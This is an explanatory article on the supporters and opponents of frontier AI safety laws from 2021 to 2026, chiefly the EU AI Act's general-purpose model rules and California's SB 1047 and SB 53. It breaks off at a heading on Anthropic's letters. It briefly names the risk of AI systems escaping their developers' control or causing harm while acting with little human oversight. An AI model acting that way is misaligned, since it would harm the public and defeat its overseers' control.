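# Who supported and who opposed frontier AI safety laws, 2021 to 2026

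## What frontier AI laws regulate and how a position on one is established

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. They aim to prevent large-scale harms, such as someone building a biological weapon with a model's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a system escaping its developer's control. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the version that took effect in August 2024 includes such duties. California and New York have since passed similar laws. Other states, other countries and the US Congress have taken up similar bills.

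A claim that a company "supported regulation" means little unless it names the bill, the version and the date. Executives sometimes ask for regulation in speeches while their companies oppose the bill under consideration. Legislators also rewrite bills every few weeks, so an opponent in April may have no objection by August.

### Duties on the developer

Most AI rules regulate how a system is used or what it produces, for example by forbidding biased hiring software or requiring labels on synthetic images. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote to California's governor in support of SB 1119, a bill about children's use of chatbots. The duties in that bill depend on who is using the product. Frontier laws impose duties earlier, while the model is being developed. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, drew this distinction for SB 1047, a California bill that Governor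 Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Other state efforts dealt with misinformation, abuse or discrimination in what AI systems produce, while SB 1047 would have required precautions before training and before release.

The EU AI Act contains both kinds of rule. One part sorts AI systems by use, from banned practices such as social scoring to uses that carry no duties. A separate part covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. The most capable of these models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and their developers have extra duties. A company could support the first part of the Act and oppose the second.

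Legislators have mostly used a compute threshold to decide which models a law covers, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26, ten times higher. The EU threshold was reportedly a compromise between 10^24 and 10^26, with the European Parliament and the Commission on opposite sides, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024).

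Some laws also set a revenue threshold. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, has two tiers (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Any developer above 10^26 operations must publish a short report with each new model, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a full safety framework. An earlier version set the revenue threshold at $100 million. A startup far below the thresholds has no duties under these rules, but it may still object if it builds on a large developer's model or hopes to grow past the thresholds itself.

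What the developer must then do varies a good deal. In rough order of strictness, the main instruments are:

1. Published safety plans. The developer writes down how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, publishes the document and has to follow it. SB 53 relies mainly on this instrument and prescribes no particular standard for the plan's content.
2. Incident reports. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
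3. Compliance audits. An outsider checks that the developer follows its own published rules and the law. Legislators removed a requirement for such audits, due to begin in 2030, from SB 53.
4. Independent evaluations. An outsider tests how dangerous the model is, whatever the developer's own rules say. A developer with lax rules could pass an audit and do badly here.
5. Liability. The developer has to pay for harm that its model causes or helps to cause.
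6. Power to block a release. The text of SB 1047 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in June 2024 barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The order is only approximate. Liability may cost a company nothing for years and then bankrupt it, whereas an audit costs something every year. A law's wording also matters, because an evaluation that developers can design themselves may be weaker than a demanding audit.

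### The kinds of actor

Large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would carry most of these duties. Open-weight developers, among them Meta in 2024 and the French company Mistral, let anyone download, run and modify a model's trained parameters, so they cannot recall or shut down other people's copies. Venture investors hold stakes in startups that use these models or compete with them. Trade associations lobby for member companies. In California, the most active on these bills included CalChamber (the California Chamber of Commerce), TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

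AI safety groups, whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, sometimes bring a bill to a legislator. Californians call such a group a sponsor, and the Secure AI Project was one of SB 53's three sponsors. Consumer and rights groups and labour unions often join for other reasons. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047, and Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, an account by a supporter of the bill, says the union's letter to the governor read as though it was worried about AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs. SB 1047 did not regulate voice copying or job losses. Here, a coalition means people or organisations on the same side of a bill, whether or not they coordinate or share reasons.

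Academics have appeared on both sides, and someone listed as an academic may also work for an AI company. Chun and colleagues list Yann LeCun as an academic opponent of SB 1047, when he was both a professor at New York University and Meta's chief AI scientist. Government officials have also taken sides. President Emmanuel Macron of France lobbied for exemptions in the EU AI Act that would help Mistral. In August 2024, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the speaker of California's Assembly to object to SB 1047, a state bill on which members of Congress have no vote.

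### Evidence for a position

The best evidence ties a named actor to a particular version of a bill, and committee analyses come closest to doing this. In California, legislative staff write an analysis before a hearing and list the organisations that have registered support or opposition, so both sides' positions appear in one document that neither side wrote. The SB 53 analysis lists Anthropic among the supporters, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and three other trade associations as opposed unless the bill was amended. It gives few of their reasons, and it notes that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after amendments the week before. Such lists also omit any organisation that never registered a position, even if it lobbied in private.

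Hearing transcripts help to fill the gaps. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) records that the chair of a hearing on 2 July 2024 allowed each side two main witnesses, with about two minutes each. Anyone else could then give their name, organisation and position.

Signed letters come next. They give the actor's reasons and conditions, and a series of them can show whether amendments changed the actor's mind. In their letter of 19 August, the House Democrats acknowledged that the Assembly had just improved SB 1047 but said substantial problems remained. However, letters are written to persuade legislators, and the most persuasive argument may not be the one that convinced the company. Researchers also have to collect letters one at a time, so they can easily find the vocal actors and miss the others.

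Lobbying filings are good evidence that an organisation spent money to influence a bill, even if it kept quiet in public, but poor evidence of whether it supported or opposed the bill. A federal filing in the United States names the issues and bills that a lobbyist worked on and gives a total sum, but lobbyists do not have to state on the form which side the client took.

Public statements rank lower still, because many of them concern regulation in general. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate committee in May 2023 to regulate powerful AI models, but that request was not a position on any bill. Campaigners' claims about who supports them also need checking. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office named the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as supporters of SB 1047, which Wiener wrote. The release also cited firmer evidence of Bengio's support, an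 opinion article in *Fortune* under his own name.

Membership of a trade association is the weakest evidence of a company's position. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), a joint letter from the Chamber and other associations, urged Assembly members to vote no on SB 1047. The letter establishes that those associations opposed the bill, but not that every member company did, because a company that disagrees may prefer to stay silent and remain a member.

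The date matters for every type of evidence. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Two years later it asked California to add rules to SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 was no weaker because of the later request, and it does not prove that the request was insincere.

### A five-step scale

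Positions on a bill fall on a five-step scale: support, support if amended, neutral, oppose unless amended, and oppose. Lobbyists use most of these terms. CalChamber's *Final Status Report* (2024) lists the group as supporting a pest-control bill, opposing a herbicide ban unless amended, and neutral on a ban on two rodent poisons. CalChamber had opposed the rodent-poison bill until April 2024, when amendments removed a new right for private parties to sue. Its neutral position reflected a lobbying success, which a list of positions made at the end of the session would not show.

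The two conditional steps can look alike because an actor on either one is asking for changes. If the legislature refuses, an actor on one step withholds its support, while an actor on the other opposes the bill. CalChamber has used both of the lower steps on frontier bills. It opposed SB 1047 outright, writing in its letter that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. A year later, it took an "oppose unless amended" position on SB 53.

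### A supporter that was an opponent

Positions need careful checking because published research can get them wrong. Chun and colleagues end their comparison of AI rules in the EU, China and the United States with a table of supporters and opponents of SB 1047, which wrongly lists OpenAI in the "Pro" group.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). The letter's subject line ends with "OPPOSE", and Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that it was joining others in "respectfully opposing SB 1047". OpenAI emailed the letter to PYMNTS, according to the outlet's article *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. The paper dates from October 2024 and discusses the veto of 29 September, so timing does not explain the mistake.

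The table cites only a shortened web link for the entry. The link hides the address it leads to, so readers cannot trace the entry to a source from the table alone. The letter also contradicts the entry. The entry could have come about in at least three ways, none of them proven.

One mistake is to confuse two bills. Five days after the letter, Reuters' *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* (2024) reported the company's support for AB 3211, a different California bill, on labelling AI-generated content. The headline does not give the bill's number, so someone searching that month for OpenAI's view of "the California AI bill" could easily have found this article instead, although it also mentions the backlash against SB 1047 and OpenAI's part in it.

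The error may also have come from the letter itself, which a hurried reader, or a program that scores the tone of a text, might take for support. In it, OpenAI supports "the intent behind some of" SB 1047's provisions, endorses three bills in Congress and praises federal safety efforts. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of SB 1047, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Or the coder may have confused the company with the former OpenAI employees who publicly backed the bill.

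The table also lists Scott Wiener as "Anthony" and Nancy Pelosi, a member of the House of Representatives, as a senator. Those errors do not affect the analysis, but the OpenAI error does. The table lists four frontier companies, with OpenAI and Anthropic in favour and Meta and Google against, and according to its caption the split did not follow traditional dividing lines. With OpenAI's position corrected, the companies are three to one against instead of evenly split.

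### Can a language model predict the sides?

With hundreds of AI bills in circulation, researchers have tried to automate some of this work. Le, Bui and colleagues presented a dataset of 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (September 2026). They asked language models to predict whether a bill would pass, which groups it would affect, and whether each affected group would gain or lose.

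Their best results came from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that they trained further on earlier cases. They measured how well it identified who is affected using F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of the model's picks that are right) with recall *R* (the share of the right answers it finds) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The model scored 0.62 out of 1 across 12 broad categories of stakeholder. On whether stakeholders gain or lose, it scored 0.85, averaged over the two classes, where always guessing the more common answer would score 0.38. For named organisations, which a study of coalitions needs, that average fell to 0.69.

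The researchers never tested predictions against stated support or opposition, so none of these scores measures agreement with real positions. Their answer key was a set of judgements about benefit and harm, some made by human annotators and many extracted by software. Two annotators who labelled the same 90 cases agreed on 72% of them. In the test closest to predicting a reaction, DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, described what each type of stakeholder would publicly do about a bill, and another model inferred gain or loss from the description. This method scored 0.43, barely above the guessing baseline and below the 0.56 that DeepSeek-V3 scored when asked directly.

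Whether an organisation gains or loses from a law does not reliably show which side it took. Anthropic supported SB 53, for example, although the law put new duties on it. The simulated actors also invented relationships. Agents playing Microsoft and NVIDIA proposed a partnership with each other on a federal computing programme, but the real companies had made separate commitments to the government. For now, establishing an organisation's position still requires finding a document in which the organisation stated it.

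### Three proposed dividing lines

People who followed these fights have offered three explanations of what separated the sides. The first is openness. According to a second Carnegie Endowment paper (2024), many critics of SB 1047 argued that it would damage the development of open models. Wiener maintained that it would not unduly burden them. If openness is the dividing line, companies that release their models' weights, and those who build on those models, should oppose frontier laws more than companies that keep their weights private.

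Another explanation is liability. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) publicised an analysis by the consultancy Encina Advisors, which concluded that SB 1047 would create substantial uncertainty about liability for both startups and established companies. On this account, companies tolerate having to publish plans and report incidents, but oppose a bill more strongly when it could make them pay for harm.

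The remaining explanation is that people disagree about risk. In a commentary after the veto, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) said that supporters and opponents of SB 1047 generally wanted both innovation and safety, but disagreed about how likely the harms were and how soon they might come. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years will accept regulatory burdens that seem pointless to someone who expects none.

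## The EU AI Act and general-purpose models, 2021 to 2024

European legislators were among the first to put duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and the dispute over those duties nearly stopped the AI Act from passing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each prepare their own version. Negotiators from all three must then agree on a single text in closed meetings called trilogues. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months at a time, and the chair drafts the governments' compromises.

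### From no rules to Article 28b

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI and had no rules for general-purpose models. Few people outside the field had heard of such models at the time, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Later in 2021 Slovenia, which held the Council presidency, added an article under which a company would have duties only if it sold or used a general-purpose system for a purpose the Act already regulated. France went further in 2022 and proposed duties for any general-purpose system that might be put to a high-risk use. The Czech presidency then wanted those systems to meet every high-risk requirement. In late 2022, however, the governments agreed on a position that left the hardest questions for the Commission to decide later.

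ChatGPT came out at about the same time. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two MEPs leading the Parliament's work on the Act, proposed classifying as high-risk any system that wrote complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, objected that this would cover many harmless activities.

The Parliament dropped that idea. Its June 2023 position instead added an Article 28b on "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls GPAI models. Whatever the model's use, developers had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and check their training data for bias. If a model generated content, they also had to disclose that a machine had produced it and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign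 groups, complained that the article covered these models only "to a limited extent".

### Two tiers and the breakdown of 10 November

At the trilogue of 24 October 2023, the Parliament gave up on equal duties for all models, and the negotiators moved towards two tiers. Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a draft on 5 November that would require every developer to document its model's performance and limits and show that it respected copyright. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in a public database, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. The negotiators still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do so within 18 months of the Act taking effect, whereas the Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself.

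Five days later, at a technical meeting, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for these models, and the Parliament's team walked out two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that he would have put the Act's chances that day at 0% to 10%. By the following Wednesday he thought they were even. The three governments had probably agreed on their position before Spain's draft appeared, since sources told Reuters that France had won over the other two when their economy ministers met in Rome on 30 October. France, which had extended the rules in 2022, was now leading the opposition to them.

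### "Mandatory self-regulation"

The three governments set out their alternative on 18 November in an informal joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They rejected "un-tested norms" and a two-tier approach, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to produce a model card, a document describing how a model works, what it can do and where it fails. The governments suggested that the card could include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

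A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report one another's breaches to it. Nobody would face sanctions at first. Legislators could design a system of sanctions, after an impact assessment, if developers repeatedly broke the code during an observation period and did not correct the problem. Jascha Bareis asked in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) how a rule could be mandatory with no way to enforce it.

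The Commission offered a compromise the next day. It kept two tiers and proposed to identify the upper one, at least initially, by computing power. It also adopted the model cards and added non-binding codes of practice, but did not mention sanctions. The text became the new basis for talks, but negotiators again made no progress when they met on 27 November, as Agence Europe reported in *AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Benifei had already suggested leaving the details to later implementing acts as a fallback, but told the same news service, in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, that this was "not the desired scenario".

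### The companies and their allies

Mistral was a few months old and had about twenty employees, but its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister close to President Macron. As minister in 2022, O told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation". A year later, as an adviser to Mistral with a stake in the company, he wrote that the Act's rules on these models would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped start an open letter from 150 European companies that complained of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks".

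Much of the evidence on lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. Its interpretations are partisan, but it obtained many of the companies' own papers through freedom of information requests. In March 2024, the group reported that Mistral and another French startup, Dust, had dined with Macron (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, later wrote that he had said something one week and seen an announcement based on it from the highest level of the state the next. The remark is good evidence of access, but the quoted words do not show that the announcement concerned the AI Act.

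Aleph Alpha, a German developer backed by SAP and Bosch (Fortune, 2023), met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. Its lobbying papers argued that the law should regulate how people use models, not the models themselves. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, used almost the same words in Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023): "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology".

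The American companies had made that case earlier. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) cites minutes of a March 2023 meeting at which Microsoft asked the Commission to focus on the risk of applications, and says OpenAI had argued the same before it released ChatGPT. Sam Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He later withdrew the threat. Meta sent governments a 134-page table that set its own wording for the Act beside the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions.

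By October, Google and Microsoft had diverged on how to regulate models. In a position paper dated 13 October, Microsoft accepted rules for models as long as they covered "only the most capable category". A few days later, Google asked the negotiators to reject the upper tier altogether, and compared the approach to regulating how a car is built instead of crash-testing it. Both companies opposed a requirement to disclose copyrighted training material. Microsoft also wanted to delete the Parliament's references to independent experts, and the US government had suggested in August that such experts "need only be 'sufficiently' independent".

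Fifteen trade associations, led by CCIA Europe, took a position closer to Google's. Their *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023) endorsed the Act's aims but asked that any rules for general-purpose models apply only to high-risk uses.

### Supporters of binding rules

Benifei and Tudorache wanted the duties in the Act itself, although Tudorache said he did not want to over-regulate these models. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, also criticised self-regulation. Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers warned in an open letter that self-regulation was "likely to dramatically fall short of the standards required for foundation model safety". On 28 November, AI experts wrote to the German government that an Act without these models would be remembered as "a historic failure". Amnesty International accused the three governments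 of putting the whole law at risk.

These supporters had different concerns. Rights groups mostly talked about discrimination and other harm that AI was already doing. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, for example, opened *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) with biased algorithms that had falsely accused thousands of people of benefit fraud. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, was more concerned with the most advanced models, whose developers warned of great dangers while racing to build more capable versions. Corporate Europe Observatory even thought talk of existential risk helped the companies by giving them access to politicians and drawing attention away from present harms. Both organizations still wanted binding duties on developers.

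### Regulating uses, and European champions

The argument for regulating uses is that the same model can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants, and only the second use threatens anyone's rights. The joint paper stated that the "inherent risks" lie in applications. On this view, regulating the model burdens thousands of harmless products to reach a few dangerous ones.

Bareis replied that a flaw in one model spreads to every product built on it. The governments' plan would therefore move the cost of compliance from a few large developers to thousands of small firms and public agencies, which are less able to correct the flaw. Some dangers also fall outside any regulated use. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives the example of a model that makes it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, and someone building such a weapon will not register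 it as a high-risk application.

The joint paper did not fully follow its own principle, because a compulsory model card with red-teaming results is a requirement that applies to the model. The governments did reject enforceable requirements, and heavier ones for the most capable models.

Their other argument was that regulation would hurt European industry. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, said Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe, and Mistral and Aleph Alpha feared that regulation would stop them catching up just as investors were beginning to fund them. But the upper tier would mainly have affected their competitors. The Future Society counted about ten developers that would fall into it, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, doubted that there would be European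 champions to protect and expected European applications to be built on American models.

Mistral and Aleph Alpha's criticism of the tiers is therefore odd. They may have hoped to reach the upper tier themselves, or objected to the duties in the lower one. Those arguing on their behalf said that tiers amounted to "regulation within regulation" and abandoned the Act's focus on risk. Not all German AI companies preferred no law to a flawed one. When Germany's approval was in doubt in January 2024, the country's AI association, KI Bundesverband (2024), criticised the Act but asked whether its failure would do more damage, because conventional companies could face months of uncertainty about using AI.

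Mistral, which published its models' weights, wanted the rules to apply to uses of AI, and so did Google and OpenAI, which kept the weights of their leading models private. Openness therefore does not explain who took which side, and the joint paper never mentions open-source models.

### The December deal

The negotiators reached agreement in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks, and the Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, all developers of GPAI models have four main duties:

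1. Keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request.
2. Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

*Article 55* also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models against theft and attack. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have systemic risk, but its developer can contest this. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission can also add a model trained with less computation if it is equally capable or has an equivalent impact. Corporate Europe Observatory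 thought in March 2024 that only OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded the threshold.

The open-source exemption is narrow. It removes the first two duties on the list, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that developers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. In the Commission's interpretation, the developer also may not charge for the model. Models with systemic risk get no exemption because, according to the Commission, users can more easily remove the safeguards from an open model and some duties are harder to carry out after its release.

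The three governments therefore lost on their main demands. The duties are binding, there are two tiers, and the Commission can fine developers from August 2026. Developers may use a code of practice to show that they comply, but the duties apply to those who do not sign it as well. (The drafting of that code, and the later campaign to delay the rules, came after 2024's vote.)

Opponents of the rules did better on the details. Article 55 leaves the evaluation to the developer, although in October negotiators had considered independent auditors for the top tier. The Act also omits the Parliament's proposed requirement to check for effects on fundamental rights. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires developers to compensate anyone for harm. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the result "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, credited "significant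 improvements on the finish line". By June 2024 Aleph Alpha was lobbying for a national implementing law with little bureaucracy, according to its entry in Germany's lobbying register, *Einführung eines praxistauglichen Durchführungsgesetzes zum AI Act* (2024).

### What the meeting counts measure

Corporate Europe Observatory published two figures for the share of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 that were with industry. Its December 2023 article, *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, gives 86%, and its March 2024 article gives 78%. *Byte by byte*, the basis for the first figure, counted 97 meetings, of which 84 (86.6%) were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

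The March article gives neither a total nor a method. A press release that the group issued with two other watchdogs (2024) mistakenly applies the 78% to officials instead of meetings. The most likely explanation is that the later figure covers the whole year, since the group published the earlier one in November. Thirty more meetings, half of them with industry, would lower the share to 78%. But the group may also have changed how it classified meetings.

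For Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, Freund (2015) analysed 4,318 meetings of top Commission officials on all subjects in *Lobby meetings with EU policy-makers dominated by corporate interests*, and found that more than 75% were with corporate lobbyists. By that baseline, a share of 78% on AI would be close to normal for Brussels, but 86% would be well above it.

The counts also leave out meetings with most of the people who work on a law. Transparency International EU points out that until December 2024 only commissioners, their personal staff and directors-general had to publish their meetings. Aleph Alpha's meetings in Berlin and Mistral's dinner in Paris are not in the counts, although the opposition that stopped the talks came from those two capitals. The counts give every meeting the same weight and treat industry as one interest, even when Google and Microsoft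 were asking for different things.

Access does not prove influence either. MEPs registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023, two-thirds of them with industry, and held 225 before the Parliament's vote in June. The Parliament then adopted duties that the large companies opposed. Corporate Europe Observatory still counts that vote as a success for lobbying, because the Parliament had dropped its plan to class systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. In *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University that traces the negotiations, Wang (2025) argues instead that the legislators held firm against the American companies until June and gave way only after European startups had won over their own governments. The timing of the three governments' reversal fits Wang's account better, and Corporate Europe Observatory itself wrote that Mistral and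 Aleph Alpha had "tipped the scales".

### Mistral's deal with Microsoft

Mistral had asked for lighter rules so that Europe could have an AI industry independent of the United States. But in February 2024, after the deal on the Act and before the Parliament's final vote, it announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers.

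The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether Microsoft and Mistral had already been planning their partnership during the negotiations. He said many people involved in the talks had noticed Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft, and the Commission said it would look into the partnership under competition law.

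The deal weakens the sovereignty argument, but it does not show that Mistral lobbied on Microsoft's behalf. The investment was small compared with the €105 million Mistral had raised within weeks of its founding, and Mistral had its own reasons to want fewer duties. The companies also disagreed on the issue that stopped the talks in November. In its October paper, Microsoft had accepted special rules for the most capable models, while Mistral criticised the tiered approach.

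## California's SB 1047 in 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, five weeks before the European Parliament approved the AI Act. Both measures put duties on the developers of the largest models, regardless of how the models were used. Unlike the Act's articles on general-purpose AI models, SB 1047 would also have let California's attorney general sue developers for damages.

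The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which it defined narrowly. They included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it while acting with little human oversight and the same act would be a crime if a person committed it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

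### From March to August

The March version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes it, required developers to decide before training whether they could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably ruling out that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as the ability to give significant help with a biological weapon. A developer that could do so certified it under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most other duties. Other developers had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol and test the model after training.

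CalChamber called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that it has not yet trained. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) also described it as confusing, and the committee removed the exemption. The opponents' criticism made the bill stricter, since every developer above the threshold now had to write a plan and assess its model.

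| | March version | June, with committee amendments | As passed in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | The same |
| Modified models covered in their own right | No separate threshold | Fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, if the fine-tuning also cost over $10 million |
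| Standard of safety | Exclude hazardous capabilities or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Outside audit | As appropriate | Certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Annual compliance audit, from 2026 |
| Developer's statement to the state | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior officer, no perjury clause |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30% | The same | 10% of computing cost, then 30% |

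The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to secure its model, be able to shut it down and adopt a written safety protocol before training began. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the attorney general the full version on request. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and it had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

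The whistleblower rules reached further than the rest of the bill. They barred developers from preventing employees from reporting a violation to the attorney general or the labour commissioner, or punishing them for it. They also protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk from a model below the threshold, and they covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers. Separately, the bill required companies that rented out large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' resources.

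### What the August amendments did to liability

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" mattered most to developers. Assurance sounds like a promise about the result, while reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, concerns what the developer did. A court would consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. No single factor would be decisive.

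The attorney general could seek a court order against any violation, but the penalties in the table applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or imminently threatened public safety. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, on top of any damages. The amendments also removed a proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have overseen developers. The board above it remained in the bill to approve updates to the thresholds, and grew from five members in the June version to nine in the final text.

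Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, costs far less than the original training. Under the bill, someone who did enough of it would become the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties. In August, legislators added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning costs so that a startup adapting someone else's model would not take on those duties by accident.

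SB 1047 defined "covered model derivative" badly. The term was meant for copies for which the original developer still had duties, but its definition also referred to fine-tuning that cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative. Legislators almost certainly did not intend that, and CalChamber assumed the opposite when it complained that developers would be responsible for any model built on theirs. A court would have had to decide whether the bill covered such copies.

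### Who registered a position, and who wrote letters

Three groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of an AI safety group; Economic Security California Action, which was more concerned with concentrated corporate power; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. By June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 39 supporters. Many were AI safety groups such as Redwood Research and FAR AI, but the list also included the California council of the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation and small AI companies such as Elicit and AE Studio. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, two digital rights groups, would support the bill if legislators amended it.

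Opposition grew faster than support, from nine opponents in the April analysis, all trade associations or business groups, to 19 in the June one, with two more opposed unless amended. Some of the new opponents, such as the California Land Title Association and the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance, had little to do with frontier models. CalChamber wrote on behalf of a coalition, so many of these groups probably signed a joint letter rather than lobbying separately.

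Neither list includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic or the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Their positions come from letters and statements, and Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) quotes several. Meta wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google wrote that it would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech". OpenAI followed with its letter of 21 August.

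Among researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose startup had a16z among its investors, opposed it, as did Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, and Yann LeCun of Meta. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trained large models, wrote in late August that California should probably pass the bill. SAG-AFTRA asked Newsom to sign it.

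Some prominent Democrats opposed the bill. Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", and KQED reported that two other Bay Area members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, had joined the effort to stop it. Wiener was expected to run for Pelosi's seat when she retired, but the record contains no evidence that this influenced her opposition.

Some staff at AI companies that opposed the bill supported it. On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The number later reached about 120, a small fraction of the companies' workforces, but signing was a risk for those still working at a company that had opposed the bill. Two former OpenAI employees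 had already criticised the company for opposing SB 1047 after calling for regulation.

### Anthropic's two letters

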